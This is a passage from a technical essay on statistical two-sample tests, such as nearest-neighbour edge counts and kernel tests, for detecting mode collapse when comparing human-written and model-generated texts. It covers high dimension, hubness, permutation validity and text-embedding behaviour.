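None of these experiments used a nearest-neighbour graph, but a short calculation shows when such a graph should have the same problem. As before, the squared distance between two points with independent standard normal coordinates averages $2d$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{8d}$, because the squared difference in each coordinate has a variance of 8.

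If the centre of the generated distribution moves by a distance $r$, the average squared distance between a reference point and a generated point becomes $2d+r^2$. The $r^2$ term does not depend on $d$, while the noise grows like $\sqrt d$.

A difference in spread behaves differently if it affects every coordinate, because the gap it creates between average squared distances grows faster than the noise. Suppose each coordinate has standard deviation 1 for generated points and 1.08 for reference points. The squared distance between two generated points still averages $2d$, but between a generated point and a reference point it averages $(1+1.08^2)d\approx2.166d$, a gap of $0.166d$. If only ten coordinates differ in spread, the gap stays at 1.66 regardless of $d$.

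The table gives each gap as a multiple of $\sqrt{8d}$.

| Dimension | Shift of length 2 | 8% difference in spread, every coordinate | 8% difference in spread, ten coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 1.86 | 0.019 |

These numbers are small, but they matter because a nearest neighbour comes from the extreme lower tail of the distances. The smallest of 199 normally distributed distances is typically about 2.75 standard deviations below the average. That far into the tail, a sample that is closer by 0.14 standard deviations on average has about $e^{0.14\times2.75}\approx1.5$ times as many candidates for nearest neighbour as the other sample. With 200 pooled points in 100 dimensions and a shift of length 2, about 60 percent of points should therefore have a nearest neighbour from their own sample. That is 20 more within-sample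 edges than expected under the null hypothesis, compared with a standard deviation of about 7.

The middle column of spread differences is not a fair alternative in Reddi and colleagues' sense, because its divergence grows with the dimension. If one standard deviation is $1+\varepsilon$ times the other in every coordinate, the divergence is about $d\varepsilon^2$, so a fixed 8 percent difference gives ten times as much divergence in 1,000 dimensions as in 100. To keep the divergence constant, $\varepsilon$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt d$. With $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt d$, the gap in squared distance is about $2\sqrt d$, which is 0.71 standard deviations in any high dimension. When the divergence is held constant, the gap from a uniform difference in spread therefore stays the same size in standard deviations as the dimension grows, while the gap from a shift shrinks.

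Chen's *Cursive* paper simulates this case. Each sample had 100 points, neighbouring coordinates had a correlation of 0.5, and one sample's standard deviation was $1+1/\sqrt d$ times the other's. The generalised edge-count statistic $S$, computed on a graph of five successive spanning trees, kept power close to one up to $d=30{,}000$, where the standard deviations differed by less than 0.6 percent. The plain cross-edge count lost much of its power, and so did the MMD and the energy distance, which compares average distances within and between samples.

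The kernel test fails here for the same reason as the cross-edge count. In *What FID Hides*, Chen shows that the usual estimate of the squared MMD is a constant multiple of the centred weighted within-sample total, with similarities in place of edges, so opposite deviations cancel. With 100 points per sample in 100 dimensions, the Kernel Inception Distance, a kernel score used to compare image models, had power below 0.25 for reductions in spread of 5 to 25 percent.

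### Dimension proportional to the logarithm of the sample size

The theory for fixed dimension assumes that nearest neighbours end up close together, and the theory for fixed sample size assumes that all distances become nearly equal. Neither theory describes the transition between these two regimes, which occurs when $d$ grows in proportion to $\log N$. The factor $N^{-1/d}$ then converges to a value between zero and one.

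Chen's paper on nearest-neighbour testing analyses this intermediate case, in which $d/\log N$ tends to a constant $\gamma$. It uses the directed graph with $k=1$, samples of equal size, and isotropic normal distributions, which have the same variance in every direction.

A shift raises both within-sample counts equally, so it appears in the weighted component $Z_w$ and not in the difference component $Z_d$. For a small shift of length $r$, the probability that a point's nearest neighbour comes from its own sample rises by about

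$$\frac{1-s_\gamma}{8}\,r^2.$$

The number $s_\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the dimension grows relative to $\log N$, so the signal weakens. The detection threshold for a shift is of order $N^{-1/4}$, as in one dimension, but with a larger constant.

For spread, Chen derives an identity that holds for every sample size and dimension. Let the generated standard deviation be $1+\varepsilon$ times the reference one, with $\varepsilon$ small, and let $Z_*$ be the nearest neighbour of a typical point when the distributions are equal and centred at zero. Then

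$$\mathrm E[R_1-R_2]\approx\frac N4\,\varepsilon\,\bigl(d-\mathrm E\|Z_*\|^2\bigr).$$

The bracket compares an ordinary point's average squared distance from the centre, which is $d$, with that of a nearest neighbour. In a fixed dimension, the bracket tends to zero as $N$ grows, so the difference component contains little information. When $d$ is proportional to $\log N$, the bracket is about $d\,s_\gamma(1-s_\gamma)$, and the within-sample counts move in opposite directions by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.

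With equal samples, the weighted component responds only to $\varepsilon^2$, by the symmetry argument given earlier, and in one dimension the test has no other signal. By Chen's formula, $Z_w$ averages about $0.39\sqrt N\,\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.035 for an 8 percent difference and 200 points. The generalised test would need about 800,000 points for an even chance of detecting this difference, while a direct comparison of the two variances would need about 1,300. In 100 dimensions, 200 points are ample for the generalised test.

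Some of that improvement comes from information, since 100 coordinates carry 100 times as much as one. But at the same efficiency, that would only reduce the requirement from 800,000 points to 8,000. The rest comes from the response changing from quadratic to linear.

The centrality of nearest neighbours also creates noise. The most central points become hubs, which inflate the variance of $R_1-R_2$. In Chen's setting, this variance grows like $N^{1+\beta}$, with $\beta>0$, instead of like $N$. The smallest detectable difference in spread is then roughly of order

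$$\frac{N^{-1/2+\beta/2}}{d}.$$

At $\gamma=0.25$, $\beta$ is about $1.4\times10^{-8}$, so the exponent is practically $-1/2$. Chen also proves that no test can detect a difference of smaller order than $1/\sqrt{Nd}$. The nearest-neighbour test therefore comes very close to the best possible rate for detecting differences in spread, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of $N$. Its rate for detecting shifts stays at $N^{-1/4}$.

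Hubs can still reduce power at the sample sizes people use in practice. Zhu and Chen (2023) build a graph that penalises points with many edges in *A new robust graph for graph-based methods*. They report substantial gains in power in various settings, and the *Cursive* paper notes that the gains are largest for differences in scale.

Chen's power theorems require $d$ to be less than about $0.45\log N$, a much narrower range than one might expect from the simulations. That allows at most two dimensions for 200 points and six for a million, and 100 dimensions would require nearly $10^{97}$ points. The response to a change in spread also converges slowly to its limiting value. With $d/\log N$ at 0.4, it is seven times that value in three dimensions and still about 40 percent above it in 24 dimensions, where $N$ is about $10^{26}$. So the identity for $R_1-R_2$ and the simulations are better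 evidence about realistic samples than the limiting rates are.

### Power with 200 points in 100 dimensions

Chen also reports the power of the generalised test at the 0.05 level for the earlier simulation with 100 points per sample in 100 dimensions. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated data sets in which the test rejected the null hypothesis, first with the chi-square threshold and then with a permutation test on a separate set of simulations.

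| Difference between the distributions | Chi-square threshold | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| Shift of length 2 | 0.653 | 0.656 |
| Standard deviation 8% larger in one sample | 0.980 | 0.967 |

The test detects the difference in spread far more often than the shift, even though the shift has a divergence of 2 and the difference in spread has one of only about 0.62. By Ramdas and colleagues' formula, a comparison of means would detect this shift almost every time with the same data, so the nearest-neighbour graph is an inefficient way to find a shift in 100 dimensions.

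The power against changes in spread comes entirely from the difference component. The averages and variances that Chen reports imply that a test using only $Z_w$, which is the classical cross-edge test when the samples are the same size, would reject in about 4 percent of cases, no more often than its false alarm rate. A researcher who ran only the classical test on this data would conclude that the signal had disappeared in high dimension, although the difference component still detects it.

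Chen also varied the dimension from 2 to 100 with the sample size fixed. When the samples differed by a shift, the excess of within-sample neighbours shrank as the dimension rose. When they differed in spread, their chances of a within-sample neighbour were indistinguishable in two dimensions, and the gap then grew steadily with dimension.

If the signal-to-noise calculation holds beyond 100 dimensions, the average of $Z_w$ for a fixed shift falls like $1/\sqrt d$. It would drop from 2.65 in 100 dimensions to about 0.84 in 1,000, and the power would be about 0.11. Restoring the power to 0.65 would take roughly 1,400 pooled points. To keep the power constant, the number of points has to grow almost in proportion to the dimension, while for a comparison of means it grows like $\sqrt d$.

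### Which collapses become harder to detect?

The test's power to detect mode collapse can therefore rise or fall with dimension, depending on how many coordinates the collapse affects. The table describes the generalised test when the number of points is fixed and the coordinates are roughly independent with equal variance.

| Collapse | Signal relative to noise | Power as $d$ grows |
|---|---|---|
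| Missing modes that differ from the others in a few coordinates | shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ | falls |
| Missing modes that differ in a fixed share of coordinates | grows like $\sqrt d$ | rises until neighbours share a mode |
| Less spread in every direction | grows like $\sqrt d$ | rises |
| Less spread in a few directions | shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ | falls |

The earlier result that dimension does not matter for missing modes holds only while neighbours share a mode, which requires the modes to stay distinct. Suppose the reference distribution has two equally common modes whose centres are three standard deviations apart along one direction, and the model drops one of them. If neighbours always shared a mode, two thirds of edges would be within-sample, and about 40 pooled points would give the classical test an even chance of rejecting. But the separation adds only 9 to the squared distance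 between points in different modes. In 100 dimensions that is 0.32 standard deviations of the squared distance between points in the same mode, and in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.10.

By the same lower-tail calculation, the share of within-sample edges falls to about 0.55 in 100 dimensions and 0.52 in 1,000. An even chance of detection then requires roughly 230 points in 100 dimensions and 1,500 in 1,000. These figures are approximate, but they show that irrelevant coordinates can make the test miss the loss of half the reference distribution, even with a sample of several hundred. For the modes to stay equally distinct, their separation would have to grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. A separation of 3 standard deviations in ten dimensions is equivalent to 5.3 in 100 and 9.5 in 1,000.

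More coordinates help if they also distinguish the modes. If the centres differ by 0.3 standard deviations in every coordinate, they are three standard deviations apart in 100 dimensions and 9.5 apart in 1,000, where nearest neighbours would usually share a mode. Having some irrelevant coordinates does not prevent this. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) studied clusters in which 10 or 50 percent of the features were irrelevant, and found that these features distorted the clusters less as the dimension rose. Adding coordinates causes problems when the number of useful ones stays fixed.

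Reduced spread in every direction is the easiest case to detect in high dimension, provided the test uses both within-sample counts. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a test by Mondal and colleagues that uses these counts in another way. The test measures how far each sample's proportion of within-sample neighbours is from its expected value, and takes absolute or squared deviations so that opposite ones cannot cancel. Under conditions similar to those for other high-dimensional tests, its power tends to one as the dimension grows, even if the sample size stays fixed.

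High dimension can also make narrowing easier to recognise when there is a shift. Suppose the reference standard deviation is 8 percent larger than the generated one and the centres are two units apart. By the earlier condition, reference points are closer to generated points than to one another when the squared shift per coordinate, $4/d$, is smaller than the difference in variance, 0.166. Below 24 dimensions the shift is larger, and both within-sample counts tend to rise. Above 24 dimensions the narrowing increasingly dominates, and $Z_d$ becomes negative. This holds only for a shift of fixed total length. If a consistent difference in style moved every coordinate, its effect would grow with dimension as fast as that of the narrowing.

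A model can also lose variety in only a few respects. For instance, its stories might differ in setting, plot and vocabulary as much as human stories do, but always end happily. If all variation disappeared in five of 1,000 equally variable directions, the average squared distance between a reference point and a generated point would be only 0.056 standard deviations smaller than between two reference points. Reddi and colleagues' example of a single changed variance is a milder version.

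Sarkar and colleagues use a modified distance that treats two points as close if each other point is about equally far from both. With weakly dependent coordinates, the power of their test tends to one if the total difference in variance grows faster than $\sqrt d$. If the change in each affected direction has a fixed size, this condition requires the number of affected directions to grow faster than $\sqrt d$, which is about 32 for $d=1{,}000$. This is a rate and not a cut-off, but five directions out of 1,000 are well below it and 500 are well above.

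More data can help detect narrower differences. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Yan and Zhang (2022) let $d$ and $N$ grow together and find that the MMD detects only differences in the mean and the total variance when $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$. When $N$ grows faster, the MMD begins to detect other differences between the covariance matrices, and then differences in higher moments. These results are for kernel tests, and a graph with one edge per point may not follow the same rates.

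Some collapses leave every coordinate's distribution unchanged. For example, a model might use comic and tragic tones equally often, and write about families and wars equally often, but make every family story comic and every war story tragic. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, prove that in high dimension with small or medium samples, the MMD and the energy distance fail to detect differences that are only in the relationships between coordinates. Nearest-neighbour tests on Euclidean distances probably have the same weakness, because when coordinates are weakly dependent, the distances within each sample and between the two samples all approach the same value.

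### When directions have unequal variances

The favourable result for narrowing relies on the isotropic model, in which every coordinate adds the same amount of signal and independent noise. Suppose instead that the data vary in $d$ uncorrelated directions with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$. The squared distance between two normal points then has mean $2\sum\lambda_i$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8\sum\lambda_i^2}$. If one sample's variances are all larger by a proportion $q$, the gap in squared distance, divided by this standard deviation, is

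$$q\sqrt{\frac D8},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective dimension $D$ replaces $d$. It equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and can be far smaller when a few directions account for most of the variance.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 directions have a variance of 10 and the other 990 have a variance of 0.1. Then $D$ is about 39, and an 8 percent difference in standard deviation in every direction gives a gap of 0.37 standard deviations, instead of 1.86 in the isotropic case. The 990 narrow directions contribute about as much to that gap as the 10 wide ones, although they carry 99 times as much of the information that separates the two distributions. Euclidean distance gives wide directions more weight whether or not they reveal the collapse.

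The *Cursive* simulation does not test this problem, even though its coordinates are correlated. The correlation halves with each step along the list of coordinates, so $D$ is about $0.6d$, which is still 18,000 when $d$ is 30,000. A researcher with 1,000-dimensional text embeddings cannot assume that $D$ is close to 600. If a few broad differences in topic account for most of the variance, adding coordinates may hardly increase $D$, in which case narrowing will not become much easier to detect.

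## When can the p-value be trusted?

A permutation test holds its level in any number of dimensions if the pooled observations are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same however we reorder them. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence is not required. Texts picked at random without replacement from a single archive are also exchangeable, although they are slightly dependent.

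If the pooled samples are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, the observed labelling is as likely as any other, so its edge count falls among the most extreme 5 percent with probability at most 0.05. This holds in any dimension, so high dimension cannot raise the false alarm rate above 5 percent, though it can make the test miss differences.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves this for any test statistic, even when the researcher uses only a random selection of shuffles. The proof requires the set of allowed shuffles to form a group, so undoing a shuffle or doing two in a row must give another allowed shuffle. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, which fill each new sample with equal numbers of points from both original samples. Two balanced shuffles in a row can restore the original labels, so these shuffles do not form a group,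 and the resulting tests reject too often.

The level can also be lower than 0.05, because edge counts are whole numbers. In the earlier example with eight points on a line, only a count of zero led to rejection, so the actual level was 0.029. The guarantee concerns only the hypothesis $F=G$, so a rejection caused by writing style does not count as a false alarm.

### Normal and chi-square approximations

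Approximations replace the reshuffling with a standard curve, and their accuracy can depend on dimension. Schilling found that his normal approximation worked well in up to about three dimensions with 50 to 100 pooled points, and adequately in up to about ten with 200. He warned of difficulties in higher dimensions, because high-dimensional space is mostly empty and many points lie near the edge of the data. His formula uses limiting values that, in high dimension, overestimate how often two points are each other's neighbours and underestimate how often two points share a neighbour. He advised particular caution with densities that end abruptly, such as a uniform distribution on a cube.

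When the two samples are the same size, only mutual neighbours affect the variance, so the error makes the test reject slightly too rarely. When the sizes differ, shared neighbours also affect the variance, and the error can make the test reject too often. Suppose one sample is three times as large as the other and $k=1$. In Schilling's high-dimensional limit, the number of edges arriving at a point has a variance of 1. If hubs raise that variance to 5 and nothing else changes, the standard deviation of the cross-edge count is about 31 percent larger than the formula gives, and a nominal 5 percent test has a false alarm rate of about 10 percent.

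A researcher can avoid this error by computing the mean and variance from the graph itself, as Liu and Chen's formulas do. The formulas are exact in any dimension, so only the shape of the null distribution remains approximate. To check the chi-square approximation for $S$, Chen and Friedman compared its p-values with those from 10,000 permutations, in 10 and 100 dimensions. The chi-square p-values were usually a little too large. Agreement improved with denser graphs and larger samples, and was only slightly worse in 100 dimensions than in 10.

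The theory supports this approximation less well than the simulations do. Early proofs assumed that the graph has no large hubs. *Limiting distributions of graph-based test statistics on sparse and dense graphs* checked the conditions of these proofs on normal data in 500 dimensions and found them badly violated. The largest number of edges arriving at one point kept growing with the sample size, and two ratios that should shrink to zero stayed in the hundreds. These violations don't mean that the p-values are wrong, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper proves the same limits under much weaker ones.

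In Chen's simulation with 200 pooled points in 100 dimensions, the false alarm rate was 4.6 percent with the chi-square threshold and 4.9 percent with a permutation test using 199 shuffles. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so neither rate is distinguishable from the nominal 5 percent, but the data were normal and well-behaved. Permutation takes little computation once the graph exists, since each shuffle only requires recounting the edges, so it seems the better default for text embeddings.

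### Hubs in real data

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied how often each point appears among the nearest neighbours of others, and called the way high dimension distorts these frequencies "hubness". The frequencies can be far more uneven in real data than in simulated normal data. Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Marching for Generative Modeling*, looked up the nearest neighbours of noisy points among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When the points were almost pure noise, a single low-contrast image received 62.2 percent of the selections and the top eight images received 92.8 percent. Only 0.17 percent of the images were ever selected.

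Hubs also form in text. *HypRAG* (2026) searched 100,000 web passages with 6,980 queries and kept the ten closest passages for each query. With one of its encoders, 97.45 percent of the passages never appeared in any list. At least 30 percent had to be missing, because the lists have only 69,800 places, but the 2,550 passages that did appear filled an average of about 27 places each. Both studies matched one kind of point against another, noise against images and queries against passages, so a test that pools human and model stories should usually produce milder hubs.

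Hubs cannot raise the false alarm rate of a permutation test, but a very large hub can make the difference component $Z_d$ useless. If the samples have equal size and one point receives a share $w$ of all edges, $|Z_d|$ cannot exceed about $1/w$, even when every edge points to a reference point. This is because the hub alone makes the standard deviation at least about $w$ times the largest possible difference. For $w=0.622$ the maximum is about 1.6, so $Z_d$ is never significant at the 0.05 level. $Z_d$ then depends almost entirely on which sample the hub belongs to.

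Zhu and Chen simulated 100 points per sample in 1,000 dimensions, with $k=5$ and a small difference in spread, and then swapped the labels of five points. The test's power fell only slightly when they swapped five random points or the five most distant ones, but it fell sharply when they swapped the five largest hubs. Each hub had about 50 edges, counting both directions, so together the five touched up to a quarter of the graph's 1,000 edges. In model evaluation, a few machine-written texts in a supposedly human sample could therefore hide a difference if they are hubs.

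To limit hubs, they choose neighbours that minimise the sum of the neighbours' distance ranks plus a penalty on the squared number of edges at each point. In 500 dimensions, this reduced the average size of the five largest hubs from 50 edges to about 22. Bai and Chu (2023), in *A Robust Framework for Graph-based Two-Sample Tests Using Weights*, keep the graph and give less weight to edges that touch hubs. Neither method uses the sample labels to build the graph or the weights, so the permutation test remains valid.

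Bai and Chu's motivating example probably overstates how much hubs reduce the test's power. They compared two samples of 200 points that differed in mean and variance, first in 31 dimensions and then with 969 added coordinates that had the same distribution in both samples. The largest hub grew from 64 edges to 80, and the generalised test stopped rejecting, with a p-value of 0.39. But the standard deviation of each within-sample count rose by only 20 percent, while the excess of edges within the tighter sample fell from 458.5 to 73.5. Most of the lost power must come from this smaller excess, and irrelevant coordinates reduce the excess whether or not they create hubs.

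Unequal sample sizes let noise from hubs into the classical test. If $R_o$ is the number of cross-edges and $R_w$ and $R_d$ are the weighted count and the difference, then an identity in Chen's paper implies that, under relabelling,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_o)=4\,\mathrm{Var}(R_w)+\left(\frac{m-n}{N-2}\right)^2\mathrm{Var}(R_d).$$

Hubs inflate the last term, which disappears when $m=n$. *Graph-based two-sample tests for data with repeated observations* (Zhang and Chen, 2017) describes a shift in 50 dimensions where the classical test has less power when the samples have 50 and 100 points than when both have 50. Using the weighted component instead solves the problem. The permutation test has the correct level in all these cases, because every shuffle keeps the same $m$ and $n$.

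### Several texts per prompt

The more serious threat to the p-value is data that are not exchangeable. Stories written for the same prompt resemble each other, whether a person or the model wrote them. If some prompts are more common in one sample than in the other, a test that shuffles the labels freely cannot distinguish a difference in subject matter from a difference between people and the model.

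Suppose there are two prompts with eight stories each. People wrote seven of the stories for the first prompt and one for the second, and the model wrote the rest. With $k=7$, each story's neighbours are the other seven stories for its prompt. The graph has 28 cross-edges, whereas shuffling the labels freely across all 16 stories would give 59.7 on average. Only 130 of the 12,870 possible labellings give 28 or fewer, so the p-value is 0.01. But the graph connects all stories for the same prompt in the same way, so nothing in it distinguishes the human stories from the model's.

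Shuffling labels only within each prompt fixes the test. Each shuffle keeps seven human labels on the first prompt and one on the second, which allows $8\times8=64$ labellings. All of them give 28 cross-edges, so the p-value is 1. These shuffles form a group, as Hemerik and Goeman's proof requires. With a smaller $k$, the number of cross-edges would vary between labellings, and the test could detect a real difference between human and model stories for the same prompt.

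Matching the prompts exactly removes the false alarm, but free shuffling still gives the wrong null distribution. Suppose each of 100 prompts has five human and five model stories, and every story's nearest neighbour answers the same prompt. If people and the model write alike, a story has five possible neighbours from the other source and four from its own, so we expect $1000\cdot\frac59\approx556$ cross-edges. Free shuffling produces about 500 on average, because it often gives a prompt more labels of one kind than the other. With a standard deviation of about 20, the test rejects below roughly 467, which is more than four standard deviations under the true null value. The test would therefore almost never raise a false alarm, but it would also miss a moderate collapse. Shuffling within prompts raises the threshold to about 522.

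If labels are shuffled only within each prompt, the null hypothesis is that human and model texts have the same distribution for every prompt. This is stricter than equality of the two pooled distributions. The formulas for the mean and variance of the edge counts assume that labels are shuffled across all prompts, so the researcher should estimate the mean and variance from the within-prompt shuffles.

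### Several texts per author

Texts by one author also resemble each other, but they all belong to the same sample, so shuffling labels within authors would change nothing. A researcher can sometimes shuffle the labels of whole authors instead. Suppose four people each write three stories, and a model writes three stories in the voice of each of four invented authors. With $k=2$, each story's neighbours are the other two by the same author, so there are no cross-edges.

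Shuffling the 24 stories freely gives 2,704,156 labellings, of which only 70 have no cross-edges. The p-value is therefore 0.00003, although the graph shows only that each author's stories are alike. If the researcher moves each author's three stories together, only those 70 labellings are possible, so the p-value is 1. The researcher could instead link each story only to stories by other authors, so that the number of cross-edges can vary when whole authors are shuffled. Shuffling whole authors remains valid because this rule ignores whether an author is a person or a model.

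Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they scan the same person repeatedly or scan relatives. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes within-block exchangeability, which allows shuffling inside a group, from whole-block exchangeability, which allows swapping complete groups. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends both to groups nested inside larger groups. It allows swaps only between groups with the same size and the same internal dependence.

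Exchangeability often fails in model evaluation. If each person wrote several stories but the model's stories are independent draws, each author's stories form a group with no counterpart in the model's sample to swap it with. Keeping one randomly chosen story per author restores exchangeability but discards data. This fix is impossible if one person wrote the whole reference sample, or if all the model's outputs come from one long conversation in which each answer depends on earlier ones, because a single group can't show how much groups vary. If the people and the model answered entirely different prompts, no shuffle can separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the model.

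Restricted shuffling also allows fewer labellings, which can reduce power. With three human authors and three invented ones, only 20 labellings are possible. Swapping all human and model labels leaves the cross-edge count unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is $2/20=0.1$, however many stories each author writes.

### Choosing the encoder or k

A researcher who tries several encoders or values of $k$ and reports the smallest p-value will reject too often. With five independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. Tests with different $k$ on the same texts are strongly related, so their combined false alarm rate would be lower than 23 percent but still above 5 percent.

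Choices made without the sample labels don't invalidate the p-value. For example, the researcher could pick the encoder that produces the smallest hubs in the pooled sample, since reshuffling the labels would not change that choice. If a choice depends on the labels, the researcher has to repeat it after each reshuffle. To choose $k$, for instance, the researcher computes the standardised count for every candidate, keeps the largest, and does the same after each reshuffle. The largest count is itself a test statistic, so Hemerik and Goeman's result applies to it.

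An encoder trained or fine-tuned to separate these human texts from these model texts would have to be retrained for every shuffle, which is impractical. It is simpler to choose or train the encoder on one set of texts and test on another. The split should keep all texts by one author on the same side, and also all texts for one prompt if the encoder could learn from them.

### Repeated outputs

When a collapsed model returns exactly the same text many times, the distances between samples are tied. Schilling's random tie-breaking preserves the test's level as long as it ignores the labels, but the p-value then depends partly on how the ties happen to be broken.

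Zhang and Chen show that the p-value can depend heavily on how ties are broken. They reanalysed Chen and Friedman's comparison of weekday and weekend phone-call networks. Because some of the networks are identical, different graphs built from nine successive spanning trees can fit the data equally well. For four of these graphs, picked at random, the weighted component gave p-values of 0.004, 0.025, 0.396 and 0.871. A researcher who reran the tie-breaking until the result was significant would not control the false-alarm rate.

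To avoid this, Zhang and Chen combine all the equally good graphs, extending a method that Chen and Zhang had proposed in 2013 for the cross-edge count. They first build a graph $C_0$ on the distinct values, here the distinct texts. Suppose text $u$ occurs $x_u$ times in the reference sample and $y_u$ times in the generated one, with $t_u=x_u+y_u$. Each equally good graph joins the copies of a text by a tree of $t_u-1$ edges, and represents each edge of $C_0$ by one edge between randomly chosen copies. The average number of cross-edges over all such graphs is

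$$\sum_u\frac{2x_uy_u}{t_u}+\sum_{(u,v)\in C_0}\frac{x_uy_v+x_vy_u}{t_ut_v}.$$

The alternative is to take the union of the graphs, which includes every edge that appears in at least one of them. Its cross-edge count is the same expression without the denominators or the factor of 2. Both versions have matching formulas for the within-sample counts, so the generalised test works too. These formulas avoid the need to enumerate the possible graphs, of which there are already 2,239,488 in Zhang and Chen's illustration with only five distinct values.

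Averaging looks safer for detecting mode collapse, because a single heavily repeated text could dominate the test if the union is used. If a text occurs 100 times, its copies contribute 99 edges to each graph in the average but 4,950 to the union.

Duplicates from independent draws should stay in the sample, because they may be the clearest evidence of collapse. If a model returns one story 50 times in independent draws and no person ever writes it, the edges among those copies correctly count as within-sample edges. But if the copies come from a cache or from a script that reused the same random seed, they are one draw, and the researcher should keep only one of them.

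### Small p-values and many prompts

If $b$ of $B$ random shuffles give a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. It cannot be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles. Some software reports $b/B$ instead, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that this understates the p-value by about $1/B$, which is negligible for a single test at the 0.05 level but dangerous across many tests.

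If a researcher tests 500 prompts separately at the 0.05 level, about 25 will give false alarms even if the model matches people on every prompt. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.0001. With the correct formula, 999 shuffles are too few for any prompt to reach that threshold, which requires at least 9,999. With $b/B$ and 999 shuffles, each prompt has about a 0.1 percent chance of a p-value of zero under the null hypothesis. The chance of at least one false alarm among 500 independent prompts is then about 39 percent, although the correction is meant to keep it below 5 percent.

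More shuffles do not help if each prompt has too few texts. Five human and five model texts allow 252 labellings, so a test on the cross-edge count cannot give a p-value below $2/252\approx0.008$. Reaching 0.0001 requires at least nine texts of each kind per prompt, and often more, because several labellings may share the lowest count. To test the model as a whole, it is better to add the cross-edge counts over all prompts and shuffle within each prompt. This gives one p-value, which needs no correction for multiple testing, and small differences on many prompts can add up. The result does not identify which prompts are responsible.

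## What does the embedding do to a comparison of human and model samples?

If human and model texts have the same distribution, their embeddings do too, whatever the encoder. So if a test on embeddings correctly rejects, the texts themselves also differ in distribution. But if the encoder discards the feature that distinguishes the two collections, their embeddings can have the same distribution, and then no amount of data will let the test detect the difference.

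### What encoders keep and discard

*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 human and 800 model essays on the same topics. With a semantic encoder, the average distance between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an encoder trained to represent writing style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The semantic distances are weaker evidence of equal variety in meaning than they look, because most pairs of essays are about different topics and both samples cover the same topics, so a lack of variety within each topic barely changes the average. Edge counts are less affected by this, since an essay's nearest neighbours are usually about the same topic. But edge counts computed with the semantic encoder could still miss much of the difference in style.

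Current encoders also capture meaning only partly. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked annotators to rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Similarity under Qwen3-Embedding-8B correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.61. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.14 with the ratings of form, which is not significant with 90 pairs, and almost no relation to whether both responses used headers. A model that lays out every answer the same way might therefore pass a test based on this encoder.

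The end of a text also affects its embedding less than the beginning does. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents or deleted parts of them. Changes at the start reduced the similarity to the original embedding by up to 12.3 percent more than changes at the end. Many encoders also ignore text beyond a maximum length. To detect that a model's stories all end happily, a researcher may have to embed the endings separately.

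Some encoders take an instruction along with the text, and the instruction changes which information the embedding keeps. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for different tasks. Embeddings from the encoder gte-Qwen2, which have 3,584 coordinates, had an intrinsic dimension of about 11 with instructions for clustering and 38 with instructions for judging similarity. A clustering instruction is probably good for detecting missing topics but poor for detecting narrowness within topics, because it seems to remove much of the variation that a narrow model would lack.

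### How many dimensions do text embeddings have?

Across the instructions and encoders in that study, the intrinsic dimension ranged from 11 to 81, although the largest encoders output 4,096 coordinates. The estimates use the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second neighbour is more than $u$ times as far away as the first with probability $u^{-d}$, so $d$ can be estimated from the observed ratios of the two distances. At $d=38$, the second neighbour is typically only 1.8 percent farther than the first.

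These estimates are rough. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), which studies the embeddings of words within a text, warns that different estimators are not directly comparable and that results depend on the encoder. Even so, every estimate is above eight, the critical dimension for a fixed number of neighbours, and is high enough to make the fixed-dimension theory unreliable for a few thousand texts.

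The dimension within a single mode can be lower. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) used small language models to write variations of one medical text and counted the directions needed to reconstruct the differences between their embeddings. Llama-3.2-1B's variations needed between 4 and 32 of the 768 directions, depending on how random the sampling was. When stories within a genre vary in fewer directions, a narrow model will show up more in the weighted component $Z_w$ and less in the difference component $Z_d$.

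The effective dimension $D$ is the relevant number for detecting a general loss of spread. It is small when a few directions hold most of the variance. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured it for 19 encoders as a fraction of the number of coordinates. The table converts some of these fractions to $D$. The last column uses the earlier formula $q\sqrt{D/8}$ to give the gap in squared distance, in standard deviations, that results from an 8 percent difference in standard deviation in every direction.

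| Encoder | Coordinates | Effective dimension | Mean cosine of random pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no similarity training | 768 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.09 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 33 | 0.406 | 0.34 |
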